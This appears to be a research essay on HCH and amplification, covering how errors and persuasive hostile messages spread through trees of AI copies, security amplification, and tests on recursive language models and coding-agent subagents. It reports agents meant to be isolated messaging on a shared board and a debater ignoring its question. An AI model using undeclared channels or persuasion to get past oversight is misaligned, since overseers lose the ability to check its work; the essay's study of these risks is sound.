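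Pointers let the mistake spread from one branch to another. In the merge sort, the misdated event ends up in the finished list, and any branch that receives a pointer to the list inherits the error without seeing page 740. Suppose that a proof of a lemma goes wrong one time in a hundred, and that a thousand branches need the lemma. In weak HCH, each branch proves it separately, and about ten get a bad proof. If they share one proof, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all get a bad one, and otherwise none do. The average is ten bad branches either way, but with a second, independent proof of the shared lemma, the chance that both proofs are bad would be one in 10,000.

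Because the list is immutable, anyone who holds the pointer can still find the entry for page 740 and compare it with the file. But branches with the old pointer will keep using the old list until someone sends them a corrected one.

In meta-execution, errors and hostile text can travel through these same channels and also through the agent's stored state. If the copies write a false note there, every later run starts with it, and the agent can't remove it until a later copy notices the mistake.

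### Accidents and attacks

These calculations treat mistakes as independent accidents, which makes checking useful. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* explains why some failures are different. He imagines that one day in a million he might feel an urge to "watch the world burn". In cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion copies, each working for one day, about 1,100 would feel that urge. Combining several copies at each node, which Christiano calls reliability amplification, could make the failure much rarer. If the rate fell to one day in a billion, the tree would contain about one such copy.

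Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes H stop cooperating. If ten copies of H see the same clever argument, all ten may stop cooperating. Security amplification is the harder problem of combining copies into a group that is more difficult to attack than any one of them.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often a group of agents fails. If n agents each have the same probability of getting their own subtask wrong, and one surviving error spoils the result, the result fails at most n times as often as a single agent. If a hub sees every answer and catches a fixed share d of the errors, the same reasoning lowers the limit to n(1 − d) times. When the workers and the hub are all copies of one person, d is unlikely to stay fixed, because an argument that fools the H who did the work will probably fool the H who checks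 it.

### Which messages reach the top

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of HCH, argues that a large tree selects for persuasive messages even if everyone in it means well. In his example, a copy far down the tree ignores its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. The copy above finds the argument convincing and passes it on, and so does the next. A very large tree produces many such messages, and a copy that receives several chooses which to pass on. The message that reaches the top may therefore be the most persuasive of them all, whether or not it is true.

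Small differences in persuasiveness add up quickly. Suppose that one in a million of the billion copies at the bottom of cousin_it's tree writes such a message, making a thousand in all. Nine copies must repeat a message for it to appear in the final answer. If each copy repeats it half the time, about two messages will get through:

1,000 × (1/2)⁹ ≈ 2

If each copy repeats it one time in ten, and the nine decisions are independent, the expected number is one millionth. But copies of one person will tend to agree, so an argument that persuades the first may well persuade all nine.

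Hostile text spreads least easily in weak HCH, because every copy writes its own answer and an argument has to survive being read and restated at each level. In strong HCH, a node can pass on a pointer to the original, with its persuasive wording intact, and a shared library can carry the text to branches that never asked about the subject. If copies persist, nodes can choose whom to consult again, so a copy whose answers please them gains influence, even if it doesn't intend to. Strong HCH with both a shared library and persistent copies is therefore the most exposed. Meta-execution has the same channels, but its copies can often avoid reading a dangerous text whole.

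Wei Dai replied that economists usually trace the failures of large organisations to members having different interests, whereas copies of one person have the same interests. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough. Wentworth answered that, in his experience, coordination was difficult even in start-ups of about twenty people where hardly anyone was trying to take undue credit. He also expects people in HCH to reflexively hide evidence against their own answers, which would help those answers spread.

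Another participant described housemates who spent hours each week negotiating pandemic rules. They replaced the rules with a charge for each person's infection risk, and the negotiations took less time even though everyone was already honest. Dai was not persuaded that time spent negotiating matters in HCH, where labour is free. That is a fair answer about labour, but it doesn't address the argument about selection, because a larger tree also produces more messages to choose from.

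A more promising reply is to let the copies run experiments to test persuasive claims. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. He also thought, without being confident, that copies of himself would watch for the problem. He suspected that most people wrongly believe the same of themselves. Another commenter proposed devoting 90 or 99 per cent of the work to oversight and incentives. The objection was that HCH would have to design this oversight itself, which may be as hard as alignment.

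Christiano describes the same danger. Patterns of behaviour that spread within a group may come under selection pressure, and some could come to pursue goals of their own. He thought applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve this, but said that the tools for analysing it were missing and that he found the subject confusing.

### How much each copy should see

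One defence is to show each copy too little text to contain an attack. William Saunders, writing about Christiano's approach, calls an H who can read long inputs a high-bandwidth overseer. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, limited set, but can pass on other material without looking at it.

In his argument for the small view, Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a well-meaning random process is to produce it. If µ(Q) is the chance that the process produces question Q, then the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). If H can split every question into simpler ones until the pieces are simpler than the simplest attack, then no copy of H sees an attack.

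Christiano gives a condition for a subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from. Half the time, his random process picks a question and then one of its subquestions. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu, or many other events, so it is more likely to turn up than any one of those questions, and so simpler. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question, which leaves a one-in-32 chance of guessing the original. Pointers help because [a] hides which event the subquestion is about. Christiano expected someone to find a better definition of complexity.

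The safe size is also a guess. Christiano supposes that a tester tries one question every 30 seconds, or about 200,000 in a working year. Ten testers would cover two million. He thinks deliberately looking for weaknesses would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions seems feasible. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders calculated that these limits correspond to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or to images of 6 to 24 pixels in 16 shades of grey.

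If weak HCH had no pointers and could use only 10⁸ different questions, and H always answered each one the same way, a table with 10⁸ rows could replace the whole tree, however deep. Pointers let a row contain an instruction about [a], which can stand for a text of any length, so the small table no longer prevents the tree from running arbitrary programs.

Being able to run any program does not give the tree good judgement. Christiano accepts that the system will lose some skills. After enough rounds, it may not know French at all and may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary, though he hopes it can recover such knowledge from outside sources. He leaves open whether enough copies with so small a view can become arbitrarily capable. One supporter of imitative amplification generally thinks H needs the large view and doubts that the small one can do very much.

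Christiano has some evidence from a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows. A player might support "It's a cat" with a claim about the ears, then support that with claims about the lines around them, until the players disagree about a single pixel that the judge can check. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, but this was after only three rounds, and the players could see the whole picture.

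His example of a "magic phrase" shows how the small view protects a copy. Suppose reading the words "not playing solitaire" makes the agent fail. In meta-execution, copies can each read one word while others work out the meaning through pointers, so the system can process the phrase without any copy reading all of it. An attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, and the copies can make that harder by choosing their wording partly at random.

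A bad argument is harder to take apart, because it may persuade through reasoning that looks sound at every step. Christiano would have copies judge whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and then judge whether a record of that process should convince anyone. He could imagine an argument that passes at every level, but wasn't sure it would then count as an attack. He later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach to security plausible.

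Splitting a task into small pieces also hides some failures. One copy might ask what the user wants, and another might ask what would best satisfy those wants. Each question is harmless alone, but together they make the system optimise for a description of the user that may be wrong. H needs to understand this danger before starting, because no copy lower down sees the whole plan.

### Judgement, table or manual

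Saunders used three pictures to explain where the safety of HCH might come from. In the first, Bob, a worker hired online, answers ordinary questions with help from other workers. The argument for safety is that Bob means well, he thinks in human ways and the messages are readable. Saunders thinks this argument is incomplete, because a growing tree of Bobs might hand control to an unsafe process.

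In the second case, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million questions meant to cover all human reasoning. For each question, the team specifies the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the answers, so H is only a lookup table. In the third case, Alice's team writes a manual, which Bob studies and follows. He acts as a compressed form of a table too large to write down, much as a trained translator can translate any ten-word sentence without a list of them all. In both cases, safety comes mainly from the team's preparation.

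Dai pointed out a drawback of these versions. Some people liked Christiano's approach because the system would learn human ways of reasoning, which might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. With a lookup table, researchers must again find and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance, and the same is true of the manual to the extent that Bob only applies it. Saunders replied that Bob could still notice a typing error, and that a team could make the table sturdier by adding misspelt versions of questions and a thousand sanity checks, but he conceded that Bob has little to notice when his view is small.

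Another commenter worried that meanings would drift as messages pass between people who understand words slightly differently. A manual can reduce this drift with definitions and examples. But if Bob is free to depart from the manual when it is wrong, a hostile argument can also persuade him to depart from it. The choice between the pictures therefore depends on whether the designers worry more about their own oversights or about H's gullibility.

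### Measurements with language-model agents

Experiments on groups of language-model agents provide some evidence about how errors spread. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and pattern, using nine models and six task sets, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. In the first multi-agent pattern, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. In the second, a central agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, all agents debated with one another, and in the fourth, a hub combined central control with debate.

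In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in a group of agents and measured how many came to state it or rely on it. They compared a hub, all-to-all discussion and two layered patterns.

| Pattern | Error factor (Kim) | Tasks solved (Kim) | Agents holding the false claim at the end (Xie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | – |
| Separate agents, no checks | 17.2 | 37.0% | – |
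| Hub | 4.4 | 46.3% | 100% |
| All-to-all | 7.8 | 47.7% | 98% |
| Hub plus discussion | 5.1 | 45.2% | – |
| Layers | – | – | 92% |
| Layers with links inside them | – | – | 82% |

The hub limits errors best in one experiment and spreads them most completely in the other, probably because it does different things in each. In the first, it checks other agents' work before combining it. In the second, the false claim enters text that agents keep reusing, and a hub can deliver it to everyone. A node in HCH can both catch errors and spread them, because it judges the answers it receives and writes the next questions.

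Xie and colleagues model how a claim spreads with a number β, the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to another in a round. An agent who hears it from m such agents adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ. In all-to-all discussion, β was 0.37, so three sources raise the chance to 75 per cent. The fitted chance that an agent dropped the claim in any round was at most 2.5 per cent. These agents resemble a persistent group more than weak HCH, where a fresh copy starts without the claim unless its question contains it. The researchers also built a layer that tracks where claims come from and intervenes when one starts to spread. It prevented the final spread in at least 89 per cent of runs. Strong HCH's pointers could supply a similar record.

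Kim and colleagues estimated the error factor of 17.2 from the extra work that coordination failures cause, not from the number of wrong answers. By their measure of failed tasks, the factor is about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 beside its theorem, but the theorem's limit is n, the number of agents, and the main experiments used at most four, so the two numbers must describe different things. In the regression, the error factor did not significantly predict success once the other measures were included. The results on factual errors are more useful for HCH. Patterns with checking reduced these errors by 22.7 per cent on average, while separate agents made 4.6 per cent more than a single agent.

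Neither experiment tests a deep tree. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models depth using records of working agents. Errors in a short-lived agent's context disappear when that agent finishes, but errors in the top agent's context stay. If each of 100 findings has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a single agent that reads them all has a 13 per cent chance of staying free of error. An agent that reads ten summaries instead has an 82 per cent chance, if each summary is as reliable as one finding. But if the agents below pass on every mistake they read, the chance falls back to 13 per cent.

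Each extra level also loses information. Rong He estimates that a level keeps about 54 per cent of the findings, because agents leave things out and about one instruction in sixteen goes astray. The figure for what agents leave out is based on how often an agent used a search result in its next step, so it counts results the agent didn't need as losses. The estimate fits weak HCH best, because a node there can't recover what a summary leaves out. In strong HCH, the summary can include a pointer to the full findings, and a node that doubts the summary can follow it. None of these studies tested agents that exchange pointers to immutable messages, so we don't know whether nodes would use pointers more often to catch errors or to spread them.

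## Telling which variant a running system resembles

Several research systems and coding tools now let a language model call copies of itself, but few of their makers describe them in terms of HCH. Such a program behaves like weak HCH, strong HCH or meta-execution depending on how its copies can exchange information, and five questions are enough to tell which.

HCH also requires every copy to have the same help. Many programs stop after one level of calls or use a cheaper model below the top level. They can still follow the rules of one variant, but they run only a small part of the tree, and the lower nodes may not be copies of the top one.

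### Five checks

1. Does a call return only text?
2. Can the caller question the same instance again?
3. Can copies pass on the names of data or instances?
4. Can one copy change an object that another has stored?
5. Does the tree answer a question, or decide what the whole system does next?

A reply that looks like plain text can still contain a pointer. For example, "The results are in notes.txt" works as a pointer if the caller can open the file, and is only text otherwise.

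For the second check, it matters that an instance of a language model has no memory beyond the text in its context window, the text it can process at once. A program can therefore let a caller return to an instance by saving that text and continuing from it.

For the third check, only names of things the run itself produces count, so page numbers in the fixed file of 1,024 events don't count.

| Only text returned? | Same instance again? | Names passed on? | Objects changed by others? | What the tree does | Variant |
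|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | Answers | Weak HCH |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Answers | Strong HCH with persistence only |
| Either | No | Yes | No | Answers | Strong HCH with pointers only |
| Either | Yes | Yes | No | Answers | Strong HCH |
| Either | Yes | Yes | No | Decides the next action | Meta-execution |
| Either | No | Yes | No | Decides the next action | None, but close to meta-execution |
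| Yes | Either | No | No | Decides the next action | None |
| Either | Either | Either | Yes | Either | None |

If copies can change one another's objects, a reply may depend on the work of copies that never exchanged a message with the one replying. Of the three variants, only strong HCH allows this, and only in Zhu's account, which gives it a writable memory. A tree that chooses an agent's actions without pointers also falls outside the three variants, because someone would have to write the agent's whole state into the opening question.

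### Four systems

Researchers built two of the systems below in 2018 with amplification in mind. They are the training set-up in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and Patchwork, a question-answering program from Ought. The third, from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), lets a model handle very long inputs by writing code that calls the model again. The fourth is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

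| System | Only text returned? | Same instance again? | Names passed on? | Objects changed by others? | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 amplification | Yes | No | No | No | Weak HCH |
| Patchwork | No | No | Yes | No | Strong HCH with pointers only |
| Recursive Language Model, depth 1 | Yes | No | No | No | Weak HCH, one level deep |
| Recursive Language Model, depth 2 or more | No | No | Yes, for text | Only through the host computer | Strong HCH with pointers only |
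| Claude Code | No, if a report names files | Yes | Yes | Yes, if subagents can write to shared files | None |

The first three systems answer questions. Claude Code also acts.

### The 2018 amplification experiments

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei used imitative amplification to train a model X on five toy tasks. To produce each training answer, H asked a fixed number of subquestions, and an independent copy of X answered each one.

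In one task, X receives a shuffling rule for the numbers 1 to 64 and must work out where a number ends up after as many as 64 applications of the rule. H could ask where 5 lands after 32 applications, get the answer 17, and then ask where 17 lands after another 32. Only a number has to pass from one copy to the next, so plain text is enough. The rule serves as the event file. Every copy of X can read all of it, H sees only small pieces, and nobody can alter it.

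The three researchers also removed the part of the model that would have let questions influence one another. X was a Transformer, a type of neural network, and it processed many questions about the same rule together, but the questions ought to be independent. The copies could still share the work of reading the rule, which made training about ten times faster.

The experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of H, so they don't show whether people can divide up real tasks, as the researchers acknowledged. X learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning.

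The checks apply only to the process that produces the training answers, which uses one decomposition step per round. The finished model makes no calls that anyone could check.

### Ought's pointer-based software

In a July 2018 progress report, Ought introduced Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions and answers with pointers, and Patchwork, a command-line tool for similar work. By December, Ought had a successor to Patchwork called Affable. Patchwork's documentation gives the most detail about how copies interact.

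Ought describes *Patchwork* as an "HCH test bed". It shows H a question, a scratchpad and any subquestions asked so far. H can ask a subquestion, rewrite the scratchpad, open a pointer or reply. After the first subquestion, H sees two pointers, $a1 to the answer and $w1 to the workspace where another copy of H produced it. H can include either pointer in the next subquestion without opening it.

In the program, H waits for an answer only when H opens it. H can ask three questions in a row, including each unopened answer in the next question, and wait only for the last answer. But if the first question fails, the copy of H answering the second may see something like "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

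H can't ask a follow-up question, so Patchwork fails the second check. The nearest substitute is to send $w1 to a fresh copy, which can read the earlier notes. This is a weaker form of Ought's "reflect" command, and the record doesn't show which pointers the earlier copy opened.

No copy can overwrite another's work, because each action creates a new version of the workspace and leaves the old one unchanged. These answers put Patchwork in the row for strong HCH with pointers only, the version that Hubinger uses in his proof. Ought, however, thought the program's design probably wasn't powerful enough for a complete HCH system.

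Patchwork lacked a budget. It reuses H's earlier action whenever the same screen comes up again, and without a budget this could go on forever, so Ought added a check for loops. If each screen showed the remaining budget, otherwise identical screens would differ and Patchwork could reuse far fewer actions. To limit this, Ought considered rounding the budget to the nearest power of ten or hiding it behind a pointer. Either change would also reduce what a copy can infer about its place in the tree.

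### Recursive Language Models

A Recursive Language Model (RLM) stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session. The top model receives only the input's length, its first few characters and instructions for reading parts of it. The model writes code, the session runs it, and the model receives a shortened version of the printed output. The code can call a model on any piece of the input, including inside a loop, and store the replies in new variables. The run ends when the code sets a variable called Final, which can hold more text than the model could read or write at once.

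An RLM could sort the file of 1,024 events with a short program that calls a model to read the date on each page, then sorts the events in Python. This takes 1,024 model calls, compared with about two million nodes in weak HCH, because ordinary code can hold a list that no copy reads. If the events had to be sorted by importance, Python couldn't compare them, and a merge sort would need up to 9,217 further model calls.

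The maximum recursion depth determines what the lower copies can do. At depth 0, the top model has the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, the default, it can make ordinary model calls, which take and return text. From depth 2, a called copy can have its own Python session and make further calls.

At depth 1, the calls follow the rules of weak HCH. The top model has names for its own variables, but the copies it calls never receive them. At depth 2, the code copies text, perhaps too long for any model to read, into the lower copy's session. That copy can cut the text up and pass on parts without reading them. This has the same effect as a pointer to an immutable message, because later changes to the caller's variable don't affect the copy already sent. The caller can't return to an earlier instance, so the closest variant is strong HCH with pointers to text.

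According to its documentation, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the RLM software offers an optional persistent session in which later user requests can draw on the stored input and history of earlier ones. The session provides persistence between the user and the top node, but not inside the tree.

The name can cause confusion because the "recursive models" of Yang and colleagues are something different. Those models follow the rules of weak HCH at any depth, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) adopts their design.

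Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs on four main tasks:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of code, with inputs of up to 4.2 million tokens.
- BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions that each require evidence from several of 1,000 documents, or 6 to 11 million tokens in all.
- OOLONG requires the model to label nearly every entry in a 131,000-token dataset and combine the labels.
- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions that require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token dataset.

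They compared RLMs with the plain model and with several agents. CodeAct runs code but reads the whole input directly. The compaction agent summarises what it has read whenever its context window fills up. They tested OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in its prompt and with the input in a file. The table gives the scores for GPT-5, out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets where they reported one.

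| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| CodeAct with a search tool | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
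| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

In the RLM runs, the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls, so the lower nodes weren't copies of the top one.

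In the table, moving OpenCode's input from a file into the prompt lowers its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 94 to 0, because the documents don't fit in the model's context window. Removing an RLM's sub-calls (going from depth 1 to depth 0) lowers its score by only about three points on that task, but by 20 on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs. Searching a large input therefore depends mostly on being able to refer to it without reading it all. Recursion matters more when the model has to make a judgement about almost every line.

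The score rises clearly with each extra level of recursion only on OOLONG-Pairs. The CodeQA scores differ by at most eight points between depths, which could be chance if the set has 50 questions, as it does in a later study. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, deeper recursion often lowered the score. CodeQA fell from 66 at depth 0 to 44 at depth 3, and OOLONG fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2, though BrowseComp-Plus improved from 44.7 to 68. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors in Qwen3-Coder's code, which do more damage when the lower copies also write code.

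Costs vary widely between runs, averaging $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25 on OOLONG at depth 2. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks when its instructions included no warning. DSPy's *RLM*, another implementation, caps the total sub-calls per run.

Zhang and colleagues also tried LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that require long chains of reasoning rather than long inputs. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 per cent, an RLM at depth 1 solved 50.6 per cent, and an RLM with hints on how to divide the problems solved 65.6 per cent. In mathematics, the plain model solved 26.0 per cent, while the RLM solved 5.6 per cent without hints and 32.0 per cent with them. HCH relies on H knowing how to divide a question, and the model often needed hints to do this in these problems.

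### Later tests of recursion

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated the comparison of RLMs with and without sub-calls, at depth 1. With GPT-5, sub-calls lowered the CodeQA score from 65.2 to 59.5 and the BrowseComp-Plus score from 89.7 to 86.0, but raised the OOLONG score from 50.5 to 53.0. With Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls helped on all three tasks. They raised its CodeQA score from 53.8 to 59.8, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found a fall from 66 to 56. Differences of this size on 50 questions are evidently unreliable.

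Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion isn't the main source of an RLM's gains. Their alternative makes eight attempts at a task, keeps those that agree with the most common answer, and chooses among them by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With GPT-5 and no sub-calls, it scored 74.1 on CodeQA and 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, better than the standard RLM. But the RLM makes only one attempt, and the eight attempts run in parallel, so the comparison equalises time rather than computation. On OOLONG, adding sub-calls to the new method still raised its score from 60.7 to 65.5.

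Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, compared recursion depths 1 and 2 using two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On a task that involved finding a phrase hidden in unrelated text, both models got every question right without recursion. DeepSeek's score fell to 85 per cent at depth 1 and 70 per cent at depth 2, while its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 without recursion, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek scored 0, 42.1 and 33.7 in the same three settings.

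Wang used one run of 20 questions for each condition, so DeepSeek's fall from 85 to 70 per cent amounts to three questions. The inputs for OOLONG were also shorter than in the original test. Where DeepSeek scored zero, Wang found that the model had worked out the answers but hadn't written them in the required format, so the rise to 42.1 may reflect better formatting more than better reasoning.

One failure Wang reports resembles a problem in weak HCH. Asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 gave the numbers that physicists use for especially stable atomic nuclei, starting with 2, 8 and 20. Wang blames the recursive calls for making the model lose track of the text. This could happen if a fresh copy received the question without the text and had to rely mostly on what it already knew, but Wang doesn't trace the error to a particular call.

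These experiments mostly used models from 2025, and newer ones may divide tasks better or need to divide them less often.

### A coding agent with subagents

Claude Code has a main agent that works with the user and can give side tasks to subagents. Each subagent has its own context window and normally starts fresh. According to Anthropic's developer guide, only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent. If these were the only rules, Claude Code's subagents would match weak HCH.

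But the main agent can also resume a subagent, which adds persistence. According to Anthropic, a subagent keeps the same ID when it is resumed, whereas in strong HCH each version of a copy has its own pointer. Because the ID is the same for every version, anyone relying on it may find that the subagent has learned something in the meantime. claudefa.st, a third-party guide, reports that subagents can also start their own subagents, up to five levels deep.

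A subagent can also start as a fork, which continues from the main conversation. This breaks weak HCH's rule that a copy knows only its question. Strong HCH allows something similar, since a node can return to a saved version of a copy, but a fork gives the subagent all of the main agent's assumptions and any misleading text in the conversation.

Shared files make a larger difference. *Agents Overview*, an unofficial guide, describes three subagents running at once: one reviews code, one runs tests and one writes documentation. If they share a project folder, the reviewer may read a file that the writer is halfway through changing. The reviewer's report then depends on when it read the file, and the change may not appear in either the main agent's request or the reviewer's reply.

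On the fifth check, Claude Code looks a little like meta-execution, because it decides what to do next for a user. But in meta-execution, copies only work out the action, and an outer program carries it out. A Claude Code subagent with the right tools can edit a file or run a command itself before it reports back. The main agent also reads the user's request directly, whereas the first copy in meta-execution sees only pointers.

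The classification therefore depends on the tool's configuration. If the subagents can only read files, always start fresh and are never resumed, they match weak HCH with a shared read-only input. Allowing them to be resumed adds persistence, though the difference in IDs remains. If several agents can write to the same files, none of the variants fits.

### Channels that nobody declared

Weak HCH requires that copies influence one another only through questions and answers. Having its own context window is not enough for a subagent to meet this requirement, though a developer may call it isolated for that reason. A single shared folder breaks the rule, even if the subagents are documented as returning only a final message.

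The word "isolated" can also refer to protecting the host computer, as it does in RLM's official documentation and README. In the default RLM set-up, the code that models write runs on the same computer as the RLM program, with access to its files, network and memory. The Docker option puts the code in a container. *REPL Environments*, part of the official documentation, classes this option as non-isolated, while the README describes the same container as fully isolated from the host. Protecting the host is different from separating the copies from one another, since a container could protect the computer completely while giving every copy inside it the same files.

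Agents can also create communication channels that nobody designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to be isolated exchanged messages on a shared board.

The reverse mistake is to count a feature the system never uses. An RLM that is allowed to recurse to depth 3 but makes no sub-calls is a single model with a Python session, so there is no tree to classify. A coding agent that could resume its subagents but always starts new ones gains nothing from persistence. The answers to the checks therefore describe one run, and may differ for another run of the same program.

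Caching is a channel that is easy to miss. It is harmless if H always gives the same response to the same input, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two fresh calls with the same question may then give different answers, whereas a cache gives both callers the same answer, including any mistakes.

Logs are the best place to start looking for channels. The RLM software can save every step and sub-call, and Claude Code labels a subagent's messages with the ID of the call that started it. An investigator can check each copy's work for details that are in neither its question nor the fixed input. These details may come from the model's training or from another channel.

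A direct test is to put a harmless made-up phrase into one branch and search for it in the others. Another is to ask the same question many times while the neighbouring branches do different work, and see whether the answers vary more than chance would explain. A positive result shows that a channel exists, but a negative result is weaker evidence that none exists, because the copies may have had no reason to use one during the test.

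## Which variant a system should be measured against

The five checks describe how a program's copies exchange information, but the choice of variant to measure the program against also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer might claim that the program gives the answers HCH would give, that it works the way HCH works, or that the arguments for trusting HCH also apply to it. The same program may need to be measured against a different variant for each claim.

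### Answers, structure and safety arguments

Comparing answers ignores how the program works inside. It is the only comparison that suits a trained model replying in one go, because such a model has no tree to inspect. Christiano compares answers when he hopes his buildable versions will reflect a person's enlightened judgement "as evaluated by HCH".

Nobody can run HCH to get an answer key, and *Epistemology of HCH* points out that the world contains no considered judgements to check the definition against. Testers therefore have to use questions whose answers they can establish another way, such as the order of the 1,024 events. The variant often makes no difference on these questions, since weak and strong HCH both name page 740 as event 418. It matters when only one variant could find the answer, which may be true in Zhu's example, where copies of a person who doesn't know calculus design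 a rocket. If a system designs a good rocket when weak HCH would reply "I don't know", the disagreement doesn't count against the system.

The comparison also needs a fixed H, a fixed thinking time and a fixed depth. In a comment under Christiano's post, Rafael Harth defines HCHᴾ as the limit of an endless series of training steps, so the training of any real model stops before reaching it. If training is perfect and each round adds one level, a model trained for five rounds should be compared with a tree five levels deep.

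Comparing structure means matching the system's calls to nodes and checking whether information moves between the calls as it does between the nodes. A system can pass this test and still give wrong answers.

To use a safety argument, a developer has to show that the system meets every condition the argument relies on, and the variants meet different conditions. If the argument relies on hostile text having to survive restatement at every level, the developer needs weak HCH, because pointers remove that protection. If it relies on each copy seeing too little text to be attacked, the developer needs pointers, which means meta-execution or strong HCH with a tight message cap.

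### Four ways to choose

One rule is to measure a system against the weakest variant that has every channel the system uses. The five checks classify programs this way. Anyone with full logs can apply the rule, but some programs, such as those whose copies overwrite one another's work, have no variant to be measured against.

But under this rule the reference changes whenever the system does. If a developer tests a text-only program against weak HCH and later lets its copies share stored results by name, the reference becomes strong HCH. The program still matches its reference, although hostile text can now reach branches that didn't request it. The rule therefore describes programs well but doesn't show when one has become riskier. It also doesn't specify whether unused channels count. Only the channels that copies used matter when describing a single run, but a claim about future runs has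 to cover every channel they could use, because an attacker may find a way to make them use it.

Another rule is to measure a system against the variant whose safety argument its developer claims, which fixes the standard in advance. If the claim is that copies affect one another only through questions and answers, the reference is weak HCH, and a program that adds shared storage fails the standard. If a coding agent's developer claims that a user's text can't hijack the first copy because that copy sees only names, the reference is meta-execution. Donovan's reading of the indirection gives a quick test of this claim, which is that the run has to start from the general question of what the agent should do next, not from the user's request.

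This rule complements the previous one because the claim sets the standard and the list of channels shows whether the program meets it. It gives no standard when the developer makes no claim, and it carries over any weakness in the original argument.

*Epistemology of HCH* summarises Joe Collman's "question-ignoring argument", which describes a possible weakness of debate, where a human judge is supposed to pick the better of two models' answers to a question. Suppose the judge wants whatever is best for the world, and one debater ignores the question and offers a cure for a type of cancer. The judge has the cure even if that debater loses, but the decision also trains the models, so the judge has a reason to reward the cure to get more answers like it. Skilled debaters would learn to offer whatever information is most valuable, which usually has little to do with the question.

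In HCH, a well-meaning H might likewise reply with something more important than what the node above asked for. *Epistemology of HCH* doesn't endorse this argument. If the argument is right, the problem comes from H's motives, so changing the channels between copies wouldn't remove it, and a system that matched any of the variants perfectly would still have it.

Using strong HCH by default is simpler, and it works well for reading Christiano's later posts. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, he meant the strong version by 2018. This default is less useful for judging systems, because strong HCH includes weak HCH as the case in which nobody uses the extra features. Every system that fits the weak version therefore also fits the strong one, as do many that don't fit the weak version.

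For trained models, the choice of variant could depend on what the model is allowed to output. In Hubinger's set-up, a model that exchanges plain strings with H approximates weak HCH, and one that can include pointers approximates strong HCH. This test works only if H starts a fresh copy of the model for each question and can't use the reply to fetch anything else. If H can resume the same copy, training has persistence even when every message is plain text. A plain string can also work as a pointer if it names a file that H can open. We can infer little about the model's internal structure from its output format, since a trained model need not contain a tree.

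### Strong HCH can reproduce almost anything

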